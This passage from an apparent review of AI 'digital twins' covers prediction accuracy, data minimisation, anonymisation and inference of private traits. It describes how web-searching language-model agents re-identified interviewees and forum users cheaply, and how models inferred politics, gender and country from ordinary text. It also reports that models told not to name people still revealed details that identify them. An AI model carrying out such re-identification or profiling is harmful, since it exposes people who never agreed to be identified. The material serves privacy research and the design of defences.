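Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how they scored their models. When a near miss earns most of the marks, a model that gives everyone a middling answer does well, so a better record of each person can improve the score only a little. The two teams also used correlation differently. Peng and colleagues checked, for each question, whether the twins put people in the right order. Park and colleagues' personality scores compare the pattern of traits within each person. Suppose nearly everyone in a county rates themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. A model that gave them all the same typical profile would score well on this measure, even though it couldn't distinguish one person from another.

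Scoring can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with the real person and with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Simulations given the interview and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they represented.

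The difference in what each team asked probably matters more. Both teams also trained conventional programs made of many small decision trees to predict some participants' answers from those of others. These programs use no language model, so they give a rough idea of how much useful information the record contains. In Park and colleagues' study, the trees used demographics and survey answers and got 72.6% of the questions right, compared with 59.3% from giving everyone the most common answer. In Peng and colleagues' study, the trees had the full record and up to 650 other people's answers to learn from, but the correlation between their predictions and the real answers was still below 0.29.

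Park and colleagues' record was informative about the questions they asked, while Peng and colleagues' record mostly wasn't. This is unsurprising, because the General Social Survey asks about religion, politics, work and family, which the interviews and questionnaires also covered. A personality test and a set of logic puzzles have much less to do with whether someone minds an algorithm reading their job application. The economic games also fit this explanation, since Park and colleagues' gain vanished when they used a record about one thing to predict another.

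The language model may account for some of the gap, since Park and colleagues used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. But Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek, and performance stayed modest at best. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask Park and colleagues' interviewees the questions Peng and colleagues used, then run both sets of answers through the same model.

### Carrying a record over to a new subject

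If relevance matters this much, a record about one subject should be of little use on another. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 54 people and three policy topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning for housing. On each topic, a chatbot asked a participant 8 to 20 questions about their reasons. A language model then had to infer what the participant currently thought, for instance whether more reliable technology made them more or less favourable to cameras. It also had to predict how their view would shift in a new situation, such as a rule that footage is kept for only two days and checked only after something has gone wrong.

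GPT-4o identified people's current views 58.5% of the time from a demographic profile alone, 74.7% when given their answers on the same topic, and 58.6% when given their answers on another topic. Someone's answers about healthcare, for example, were almost no help in predicting their views on cameras. For predicting shifts in people's views, the three figures were 39.8%, 63.1% and 44.6%.

Using the full interview instead of five answers improved accuracy on current views by about 5 points, though that gain is uncertain with so few participants. It didn't help with shifts in views, where accuracy stayed within 1 point however much the model read. The best system came within about 7 points of people's own consistency on current views, but the best model for shifts was 17 points short. These benchmarks are rough because only 13 people took the retest, and some newer models may do better.

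The models typically erred by predicting that people's views would stay the same. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly identified whether a participant's view had changed only about half the time, although it usually got the direction right when it detected a change. Suppose Nuala's model still predicts that she supports a reform after the government has added a fee she dislikes. Giving the model more of what she said before the fee was added is unlikely to help, and the university would do better to ask her one new question.

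Li and colleagues think that models match related statements within a topic without capturing how a particular person reasons. If that's right, the two-hour interview in Park and colleagues' study worked well mainly because it touched on many of the survey's topics. A university that wants Nuala's views on cameras should probably ask her five questions about cameras rather than collect her life story.

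### Estimates for populations and groups

Survey companies often want to know what share of the country agrees with a statement, or whether old and young people disagree about it, rather than how Nuala herself would answer. Errors about individuals might cancel out in these group results, so less data about each person might be enough.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried to estimate public opinion using digital twins of people on its survey panel, built from their demographic profiles and earlier answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the estimates were poor, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers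 look nearly universal, so their errors evidently didn't cancel out.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) examines what the demographic profile contributes. It uses two American surveys, one of 1,000 Pew panel members on economic inequality and one of 1,513 people on national identity. For every question, the researchers gave the language model eight of the respondent's answers to other questions and varied the profile that went with them.

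In one version, the model got the respondent's real profile, with 15 details such as age, income and religion. In another, it got the profile of a different respondent, picked at random, so it might read Nuala's eight answers under the description of a 23-year-old accountant. Other versions replaced her profile with a stranger's census record or an invented persona, or cut the real one to ten, seven or four details. A final version had no profile. By Wang and colleagues' definition, an estimate needs the real profile only if that profile works better than no profile and better than every profile that doesn't describe the respondent.

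They tested eleven open-weight models on both surveys and three hosted models on the Pew data. For individual answers, the real profile reduced the typical open-weight model's error by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other, because the eight earlier answers already provided most of the useful information. The improvement was about twice as large for two hosted OpenAI models, and a census profile could not replace the real one. More capable models may therefore benefit more from a person's real data, but using a hosted model also means sending that data to another company.

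For national totals, however, another respondent's profile, chosen at random, improved the open-weight models' accuracy about as much as the respondent's own, and so did a census record or a short invented persona. Among the hosted models, GPT-6.1 Terra was an exception, gaining only a third as much from a random respondent's profile as from the respondent's own. With the earlier answers alone, the open-weight models' totals were between 22 and 51 percentage points away from the real ones, and adding the respondent's own profile typically reduced that error by less than 1 point.

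Only comparisons between groups clearly needed the real profile. Wang and colleagues took 1,281 differences of at least 5 points between groups in the Pew survey and counted how many the models reproduced.

| Profile given with the eight answers | Group differences the typical open-weight model reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| The respondent's own, 15 details | 41.8% |
| The respondent's own, cut to ten | 40.0% |
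| The respondent's own, cut to four | 31.3% |
| Another respondent's, 15 details | 11.6% |
| A census record, ten details | 12.9% |
| An invented persona, four details | 18.0% |

The real profile nearly doubled the number of correct comparisons, and a wrong profile was worse than none. Trimming the profile mostly hurt accuracy on comparisons that depended on the missing detail. For example, the ten-detail profile left out religion, and the share of religious differences that the models got right fell from 23% to 13%.

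Even with the real profile, the models missed more than half of the differences. A conventional statistical model given the same information, and fitted to other respondents' answers, reproduced 82%.

The swapped profiles also showed that the language models' predicted differences between income groups came mostly from the income stated in the prompt. In the real survey, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than people on $30,000 to $50,000 to own shares or funds outside a retirement account. After the swap, the predictions differed by 51 points between the income groups stated in the prompts, but by only 2 points between the respondents' real income groups. The models predicted what a typical rich or poor person would answer and made little use of the individual's other answers. A company that checks its digital twins by confirming that the rich ones are more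 likely to own shares would learn almost nothing about whether each twin represents its own person.

This habit distorts people's opinions more than facts about their circumstances. The models reproduced 76% of the differences in matters such as debts and savings but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. In the Pew data, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models reversed this difference. The errors were largest for religion and ethnic origin, both special category data. People in these groups would have to disclose some of their most protected details, yet their models would be among the least accurate.

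Wang and colleagues found that models usually make groups look too similar, whereas Pew found exaggerated differences. This may be because Pew took a single answer from each twin, while Wang and colleagues used the probability the model gave to every option. Suppose a model gives each Democrat a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement and each Republican a 40% chance. The average probabilities differ by 20 points. But if each twin gives its most likely answer, all the Democrats agree and all the Republicans disagree, so the difference becomes 100 points.

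### Testing before disclosing

Wang and colleagues propose an audit that a survey organisation could run before it puts people's profiles into prompts. The organisation first lists the estimates it plans to publish and how accurate each must be. It then takes questions its panel has already answered, hides the answers, and asks the model to predict them with no profiles, with the real profiles and with swapped profiles.

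Next, the organisation sorts the predictions from the swapped version both by the profile in the prompt and by the respondent's real details, and compares the results with those of an ordinary statistical model. This shows how much the language model relies on labels. For each characteristic and type of question, the organisation also counts the group differences that the model reproduces, misses and reverses. It needs these counts as well as an average because the real profiles reduced the small Llama model's average error in the Pew comparisons but added a net 104 reversed differences.

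If several versions are accurate enough, the organisation uses the one that discloses the least personal data. If none is, it can ask a small number of real people the new questions and use their answers to correct the model's estimates. This correction may let it keep the profiles out of the prompt.

The audit can only test old questions, but companies want digital twins mainly for new ones. Wang and colleagues think that models may rely on labels even more for new questions, and they worry that the audit could become a formality. The audit also uses the data it is supposed to protect, because the organisation must put real profiles into prompts to find out whether they should be included. The organisation can at least keep the data in-house by running open-weight models on its own computers, as Wang and colleagues did with the survey on national identity. Despite these limits, the audit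 is clearly better than assuming that a richer profile must help.

### Collecting less

More data improves a model's answers to some questions but not others, so under data minimisation "more data makes a better model" is a poor justification for a large record. The holder has to say what it will ask the model and how accurate the answers must be.

Nuala's university could run a pilot to find out what data it needs. It could interview fifty volunteers in full, remove parts of their transcripts as Park and colleagues did, and see where accuracy levels off. The other thousand people would then have to answer only the questions that improved accuracy, though the fifty volunteers would still give up their privacy.

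For some purposes the university may not need a language model. The decision trees in Park and colleagues' study did about as well without the interview as Claude did with the interview and survey answers, and the university can run them on its own computers. They work only for questions that other participants have already answered, so they can't replace a model meant to predict reactions to something new.

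Collecting a large record is easier to justify when mistakes are serious. Someone testing a leaflet probably doesn't need three or four more correct answers in 150, but a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient might want every one of them, and many people would gladly answer questions for two hours to make that possible. However, none of these studies tested predictions about medical treatment, and the results from the economic games suggest that a life story may not help with every kind of choice.

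A small average loss could also come from large errors about the people who least resemble their neighbours, such as Nuala once her religious history is removed. The university should therefore check accuracy for such people separately before it trims the record.

Data minimisation depends on a stated purpose, so it is hardest to apply to a model that anyone may ask about anything. Park and colleagues point out that rich self-reports are expensive and so make most sense for simulations with many different uses. That is sensible budgeting, but leaving researchers to decide on the uses later hardly counts as stating a purpose.

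Holding data and showing them to a model are also separate decisions. A survey company can keep Nuala's religion in its own files, leave it out of the prompt, and still sort the model's answers by religion afterwards. Leaving it out would make comparisons between Catholics and atheists less accurate, but would barely affect the accuracy of the national totals.

None of these ways of using less data makes Nuala anonymous, because even a short record can single a person out. In Wang and colleagues' data, four demographic details and eight survey answers were enough to make nine in ten respondents unique.

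## Can the data be made anonymous?

Nobody has yet made a life-story interview anonymous while keeping enough of it to build a good model of the speaker. Software removes names well, but it leaves a combination of ordinary facts, and language models that search the web can now easily work out who those facts describe. Some defences greatly lower this risk, but the strongest also remove much of what the interview reveals about the speaker.

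### How ordinary details combine

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) traces the problem back to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found in 2000 that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Each detail alone fits thousands of people, but 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two genders make 58,400 combinations. A ZIP code may have only 8,000 residents, so most of them are the only person there with their combination.

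A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that people's tastes can also identify them. Netflix had released its customers' film ratings, without names, for a public contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov matched some of these customers to public profiles on the film website IMDb. A shared obscure film counted for more toward a match than a shared popular one, and they accepted only matches that scored high enough.

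Survey answers can single people out just as film ratings can. Wang and colleagues counted how many of their 1,000 Pew respondents were unique in the public file of all 6,878 people who answered the survey.

| Details known about a respondent | Share unique in the file | Equivalent number of combinations, *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Region, sex, age group and education | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| Eight survey answers | 18.0% | about 4,000 |
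| Both | 90.4% | about 68,000 |

The last column comes from a simple approximation. Suppose *n* people are spread evenly and at random over *K* possible combinations. The chance that any one other person shares Nuala's combination is 1/*K*, so the chance that none of the other *n* − 1 people does is

(1 − 1/*K*)^(*n* − 1) ≈ exp(−(*n* − 1)/*K*)

This is also the share of people who should be unique. For the ZIP code with 8,000 residents, the share is 87%, though the match with Sweeney's figure is partly luck, because ZIP codes vary greatly in size. *K* equals (*n* − 1) divided by minus the natural logarithm of the share. For the Pew file, *K* is about 1,000 (6,877/6.91) with the four demographic details, about 4,000 (6,877/1.71) with the eight answers, and about 68,000 (6,877/0.101) with both.

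Adding the demographic details to the answers has the same effect as splitting every group of people with identical answers 17 ways. Hardly anyone is unique on the demographic details alone, and fewer than one in five are unique on the answers alone, but someone who has both can single out nearly everybody.

*K* is not a count of real combinations, because people are not spread evenly across them. Four regions, two sexes and a few bands of age and education make a few hundred combinations at most. If the 1,000 respondents were spread evenly over those, several would share each one and nobody would be unique. One respondent was unique, presumably because that person belonged to a rare group. Answers are also correlated. Someone who thinks the government should provide housing will often think it should provide health care too, so many people give the same set of answers and a few give unusual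 ones. An average therefore hides a lot of variation, and people who, like Nuala, don't fit the usual pattern are most at risk.

A row can be unique in a file without revealing whose it is. Wang and colleagues estimate that a typical respondent shares the four demographic details with about 1.5 million American adults. To find Nuala's row, someone would have to know that she took part and know some of her answers. Her former husband probably knows a dozen of them, so if he knew she took part, he could find her row and read the rest.

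### What language models changed

The Netflix method needs a table of ratings, so it doesn't work on interviews. Until recently, identifying an interviewee was rarely worth the effort, because someone had to read the transcript, guess which details mattered and spend hours searching.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. Li used a language model with web search to link six of the 24 to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a joint paper leaves a handful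 of candidates.

In several cases, the project could be identified only by combining answers, including details drawn out by the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. Nuala's interviewer asks far more follow-ups than a human survey-taker would. Identification could hurt these scientists, some of whom had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own skills. Li expects more of them to become identifiable as they publish work that was still in progress when they were interviewed.

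Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine of the names to be right. They couldn't be sure, because only Anthropic and the participants know who was interviewed.

They therefore also tested the system on people whose names they knew, 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from a description of each user and asked the system who the person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Its precision, the share of its claimed matches that were right, was 90%. Its recall, the share of all 338 people it identified correctly, was 67%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

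These people were easier to find than most. Someone who links a forum account to a CV, which the system can find online, has little reason to hide an employer or a home town. Someone using a pseudonym to avoid an abusive relative will reveal less. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall is probably too high for ordinary users, but argue that their precision should hold, because a system that gives no answer when its confidence is low should do the same for those users.

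That argument is only partly convincing, since precision also depends on how many people can be found. Suppose a system finds half of the people who can be found and wrongly names 1% of the rest. If 500 people in 1,000 can be found, it names 250 correctly and 5 wrongly. If only 10 can be found, it names 5 correctly and about 10 wrongly. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the surest matches. A related system matched two halves of the same Reddit user's history. Lermen and colleagues calculated that it would still find about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision when only one user in 10,000 had a match. But two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's separate accounts would.

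People who disclose more are much easier to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues matched users across film forums on Reddit. At 90% precision, they found 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidate accounts mattered less. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at the same precision fell only from 68% to 55%.

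Two studies of all 1,250 Anthropic transcripts give the best estimate for ordinary interviews. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reports verified matches for 43 transcripts, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) counts 53, including some narrowed down only to a small group, such as a paper's authors. So most professionals who give an interview about their work are probably still hard for a stranger to find, although these figures exclude matches that nobody can verify.

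It's difficult to say whether Nuala could be identified. She has no publications, but her interview covers her whole life, and an old newspaper article about the mobile library might be enough to identify her. Nobody has run such a test on two-hour life stories. These experiments also didn't test whether neighbours could identify someone, and neighbours wouldn't need to search the web.

Wrong matches also do harm. If someone attributed Nuala's transcript to the mobile librarian in the next county, they would wrongly believe that woman had a history of depression and a brother with an arrest record.

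### Redaction

Redaction programs mask or replace names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, and they do this fairly well. *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that when identifiers appear in their usual form, the tools remove most of the direct ones, and the remaining risk comes mainly from indirect ones. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaced personal details with invented ones and asked Claude to recover the originals, and Claude recovered none in 100 attempts.

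An attacker doesn't need to recover the name, however, if the rest of the text identifies the person. To test this on interviews whose subjects they knew, Wen and Li had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of the people described. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training, so taking a page offline doesn't always prevent identification.

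To test defences, Wen and Li used 143 interviews in which at least one of twelve attacking systems had already identified the person. Masking names and other standard entities reduced the systems' average success rate from 75% to 62%, but at least one system still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. The masking program had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because people were identifiable mostly from ordinary phrasing, such as a job described together with a project and a span of years.

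*LLM-Redactor* (2026) shows why this is hard to fix with the example of a text about "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". The relationship identifies the executive, but removing it leaves nothing to discuss. In a test of 20 such texts, a language model judged that at least 95% still identified the same person or organisation after redaction or rephrasing. The judge was a small model, so the exact figure means little, but the difficulty is real. Similarly, Nuala's nine years as a shop steward help to identify her, but they also help a model predict her views on strikes.

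More selective redaction works better. Wen and Li trained a small model to find risky passages, using the details that earlier attacks had relied on as examples. Removing those passages, which made up 2.6% of the text, cut the average success rate to 35%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked about as well, although some of the attacking systems detected the contradictions and classed them as transcription errors. False details are a poor choice for a personal value model, though. If the program changed Nuala's union post to a job as secretary of a golf club, the model would use that as evidence about her politics.

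### Rewriting and summarising

A language model can also rewrite the whole transcript in vaguer terms. Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had traced. Three AI systems with web search then tried to identify the interviewees again.

| Treatment | Identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar items | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
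| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to preserve | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight standard attributes | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with a list of risky details for each person | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |

"Content kept" is the share of 4,758 pairs that a language model could still recover from the rewritten text. Each pair links a fact about the interviewee's background to something the interviewee said.

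In Li and colleagues' own method, AURA, a model with web search first lists the details that might identify this particular interviewee, as well as standard ones such as age and occupation. A second stage rewrites the text repeatedly until a language model can no longer infer these details, then compares the result with the original to see which passages had to change. AURA writes several replacements for those passages only and keeps the version that reveals least. For Nuala, the list would presumably include the mobile library, which a standard list of attributes might reduce to "works in a library" or omit.

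This is the best result so far for text that people can still read, and the test was hard because the researchers had already traced every interviewee. But AURA does not guarantee anonymity. The strongest attacker still found six or seven of the 53 people, depending on the version of AURA, and later models may find more. Li and colleagues recommend telling participants about the remaining risk and testing a text against several attackers before releasing it.

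It is unknown how much accuracy a personal value model would lose if its data were anonymized. About a quarter of the pairs disappear, and a model relies on such links between a person's background and their opinions. But many survey predictions may not depend on the exact details that identify someone. Park and colleagues' bullet-point summaries lost almost no accuracy, though they weren't designed to hide the person's identity. Someone could test this by rewriting Park and colleagues' transcripts with AURA, trying to identify the participants, and running the same survey questions again.

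Summarising many people's data together hides individuals better, though not perfectly. Anthropic's system Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, groups similar conversations with Claude and writes a short summary of each group. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that such summaries can leak identifying strings, especially when they include quotations. Clio uses a language model to check each summary for privacy, but *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that the checker often missed leaks of some ambiguous names.

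In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on a copy of Clio, using made-up medical conversations. An outsider who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom and could add conversations to the collection recovered the target's illness from the group summaries in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that outside auditors had failed to re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider attackers who add conversations.

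A university could publish its findings this way with fairly little risk if it controls who contributes data. But a model can't learn what Nuala thinks from a summary of fifty people.

### Restricted access

Restricting access limits who can try to identify a record, but the record remains identifiable. According to Lermen and colleagues, earlier research on supposedly anonymous tables concluded that the only effective protection was generally not to release them. Several researchers who study re-identification now follow that advice. Wen and Li are keeping even their synthetic interviews private and plan a service that would let other researchers run evaluations under supervision. Anthropic, by contrast, published its transcripts with participants' agreement and told Li that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

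*LLM-Redactor* suggests keeping such text off outside servers or sending it to a trusted enclave, a sealed part of a remote computer that even the operator can't look into. Either way the record stays intact, so a personal value model loses no accuracy to redaction. Nuala's university could run an open-weight model on its own machines. In Park and colleagues' study, an open-weight model was slightly less accurate than Claude until the team fine-tuned it.

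The restrictions have to cover the model as well as the transcript. If the university restricts access to the transcript but lets anyone question a model that has it in the prompt, someone who asks enough questions may recover much of it. Instructing the model to be discreet gives only weak protection. When Wen and Li told AI systems not to identify interviewees, the average success rate at identifying them fell to 22%. But in 58% of the cases where a system withheld the name, it described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details.

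Nobody has published a measure of how often approved researchers identify participants, deliberately or by accident. The risk depends on the people involved, the contracts and the number of copies. Leaks are permanent, so a transcript that leaks in 2026 will still be available to search with whatever tools exist in 2036.

### Differential privacy

Redaction and rewriting can fail when a better AI system comes along. Differential privacy is meant to withstand that. It adds random noise to a calculation so that the result depends very little on any one person's data, whatever an attacker knows or can do. Let *D* and *D′* be two collections that differ only in Nuala's record, and let *M* be the program that produces the published output. For every set of possible outputs *S*, the program must satisfy

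*P*[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × *P*[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε*, often called the privacy budget, limits how much her record may change the odds, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. With *ε* = 1, e^*ε* is about 2.7. If her employer would have had a 1% chance of reaching some conclusion from the published data without her record, including it raises that chance to at most about 2.7%. With *ε* = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection.

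Some programs apply the noise to a single text, replacing its words one at a time. Li and colleagues tested such a program on their 53 interviews. At *ε* = 10 for each word, no attacker identified anyone, but only because the program had destroyed all of the content. At *ε* = 140, the text kept 59% of its content and attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. Both settings are too high for the mathematical guarantee to provide meaningful protection, especially since the *ε* values of thousands of words add up.

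The method works better for whole collections. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a trusted holder such as a hospital keeps the real records and publishes synthetic ones with similar overall patterns. In 2025 this still lowered the quality of the text a lot. *SynthTextEval* (2025) found that private synthetic text leaked less personal information than ordinary synthetic text but was less useful for training other programs. *SynBench* (2025) found that synthetic text rarely matched real data even when no noise was added, that no method was best in every case, and that one method produced useless output on several collections under strict privacy budgets.

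Newer methods lose less accuracy under a strict privacy budget. In *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026), a program that learned from synthetic medical text was 32.7% accurate with a strict budget of *ε* = 1 and 32.5% accurate with a looser budget of *ε* = 4.

None of this progress helps with a model of one person. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) states as a goal that unusual texts should have no close counterpart in the synthetic output, and Nuala's life story is an unusual text. A personal value model is useful only if its answers depend on who gave the interview, and differential privacy limits that dependence. Suppose the university allowed a total budget of *ε* = 1 for the model's answers to 150 survey questions and divided it equally. Nuala's record could then raise or lower the probability of any one answer by less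 than 1% of its value, so the model would give nearly the same answers for her as for anyone else.

Differential privacy could still protect the participants whose interviews train a shared model. The university could add noise while fine-tuning on a thousand people, so that the finished weights reveal little about any one of them. But to predict Nuala's own answers, someone would have to put her record in the prompt.

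## What can a model infer that the person never said?

A model can often infer someone's politics, gender or country from text about other things, and it will answer questions that the person's record doesn't address. It's much less reliable on rare traits, where most of the people it identifies as having the trait may not have it. Nuala can decide what to tell an interviewer, but she can't check these inferences in advance. Some of them are also about people who never spoke to the interviewer.

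### Stated, implied and guessed answers

A model may answer a question about Nuala correctly because she stated the answer or because the model inferred it. To separate the two, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the full transcripts of 200 participants. For each of the 150 survey questions, Claude judged whether the person had stated the answer, implied it or done neither, and it had to cite a passage for any answer it judged stated or implied. On average, participants stated about 16 of the answers (10.5%) and implied about 46 (31%), leaving about 88 with no clear basis in the transcript.

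Some of the implied answers are close to certain. Someone who says they rarely miss an election presumably voted in 2016. Others are more speculative, as when Claude inferred one participant's opinion on school prayer from the remark that "nobody should be able to dictate how you live your life".

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Descriptions of oneself | 16% | 72% |
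| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

So the model can find many of the facts about a person in the interview, but almost none of their opinions. Even for the 88 questions with no clear basis, the model did about 5 points better with the interview than with a demographic profile. Either the transcript as a whole contains hints that no single passage does, or Claude missed some relevant passages when sorting. Either way, if Nuala crossed out everything she said that seemed to bear on assisted dying, the model might still predict her view a little better than it would from her age and sex.

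Questionnaires leave more to inference than interviews do, though they look less intrusive. When Park and colleagues repeated the exercise with participants' other survey and personality answers, only 5.5% of the missing answers were stated outright, but 55% were either stated or implied.

Anyone using Nuala's model sees only the answer, so they can't tell a guess from something she said. The university could fix this with fairly little effort by labeling each answer as stated, implied or guessed and including the passage it is based on, much as Claude did for the 200 transcripts.

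### Politics from ordinary conversation

Researchers were inferring private traits from harmless-looking data long before language models. Michal Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes in 2013, and others have used browsing histories and music listening. These methods needed a large set of people whose traits the researchers already knew, and a program trained for the task. A language model has already picked up many of the same associations from the web, so a prompt is enough. Robin Staab and colleagues studied this in 2023. Lermen and colleagues conclude from that work that the models don't necessarily find anything a skilled investigator would miss, but they make the investigation take much less effort.

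Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this on American politics. They collected arguments by 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org, and comments by about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in one of two partisan forums. GPT-4o then guessed each person's party from one text at a time and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

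The study reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here. From a single text on a topic other than politics, GPT-4o scored 0.61 on Reddit. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers predicted each user's party by a vote across only the texts GPT-4o was most confident about. The same method scored 0.69 on Debate.org. Texts about religion were almost as revealing there as texts about politics (0.74 against 0.75), while texts about sport, music and fashion were much less revealing.

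Discussions of religion can include explicit politics, so Lee and colleagues also removed texts that a separate program classed as political. The models still did well. Some of the useful words were cultural references that have become politicised, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

The Reddit users were probably easy to classify, because people whose comments please fellow partisans tend to hold typical partisan views. The study also left out independents. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. GPT-4o was little better than chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest and scored above 0.8 where its confidence was highest. A careful university could use these confidence levels to withhold doubtful answers, and a campaign could use them to choose whom to target.

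### Chat histories with the disclosures removed

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, mostly about work, study and habits. Direct statements of sexual orientation appeared in only 0.1% of those messages.

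Zaman and Garimella then removed every message in which an open-weight Llama model found an explicit statement of age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the same model the remaining messages from 1,057 histories and asked it to infer three traits. Using one model for both steps was a good choice, because it could draw only on messages in which it had found no such statement. The scores below are again F1, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

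| Trait | Most common answer for everyone | Conventional program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model needed only the first 5% of the history for at least half of the users whose gender or country it settled on correctly. Age was much harder to infer, and the model barely outperformed the conventional program on it.

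For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories and answers about religion, income and voting. The model scored 0.71 when predicting religion from ChatGPT histories, but calling every participant Hindu would score the same if the group matched India's population, which is about 80% Hindu. YouTube searches gave 0.83, so they probably did reveal something about religion. Voting preference was hard to predict from any source, with a best score of 0.52.

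Zaman and Garimella also asked about caste but refused to test whether the model could infer it, because a working test might help to legitimise caste profiling. Their decision is understandable, but it leaves the evidence weakest for the inferences people have most reason to fear. None of these experiments tested whether a model could infer health or sexual orientation either. *Beyond PII* (2025) also notes a shortage of real-world data for this kind of research.

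In Park and colleagues' transcripts, Claude found a stated or implied answer to 84% of the personality questions on neuroticism, roughly the tendency to feel anxious or low, compared with 29% of those on openness to new experience. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) found that even lightweight programs could often beat a naive guess at the personality type, gender or country of Reddit users, though results varied a lot between forums.

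Nuala's university could test directly whether the model can infer health information. It could delete the passages where participants mentioned treatment for depression, then ask the model which of all the participants had been treated. To check the results, it would need to ask every participant about treatment in a questionnaire, since some may have been treated without mentioning it in the interview.

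People can try to protect themselves by editing what they write, but *Beyond PII* reports that they fall short because the work is tedious. They also may not know what to remove. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that a detail that is harmless alone may reveal something unexpected when a model combines it with others.

### Wrong inferences

Suppose an insurer gets hold of models of 1,000 people and uses them to find out who has a drinking problem. Fifty of them (5%) do. The test catches 80% of those who have the problem and clears 90% of those who don't. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 drinkers, and also 95 of the other 950 people. Of the 135 people it flags, only 40 have a drinking problem:

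(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

The insurer could truthfully advertise that its test is correct for 89.5% of people, although a test that cleared everybody would be correct for 95%. The test would have to clear 99.5% of the people without the problem for nine in ten of its flags to be correct. If half of the people had the problem, 89% of the original test's flags would be correct. Good results at telling Republicans from Democrats, in samples split about evenly between them, are therefore weak evidence that a model can identify rare traits.

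Nuala mentioned a divorce and a history of depression, so she might well be among the 95. A correct inference would expose something she had chosen to keep to herself. A wrong one would raise her premium just as much, for a problem she doesn't have, and she couldn't easily correct it because nobody has told her about it. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a man whom a model labels gay is in danger whether or not the label is true.

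Unreliable inferences protect people only if those who use the model know how often it is wrong and are cautious about acting on its inferences. The insurer may not care about the errors, as long as the people the model flags cost more on average.

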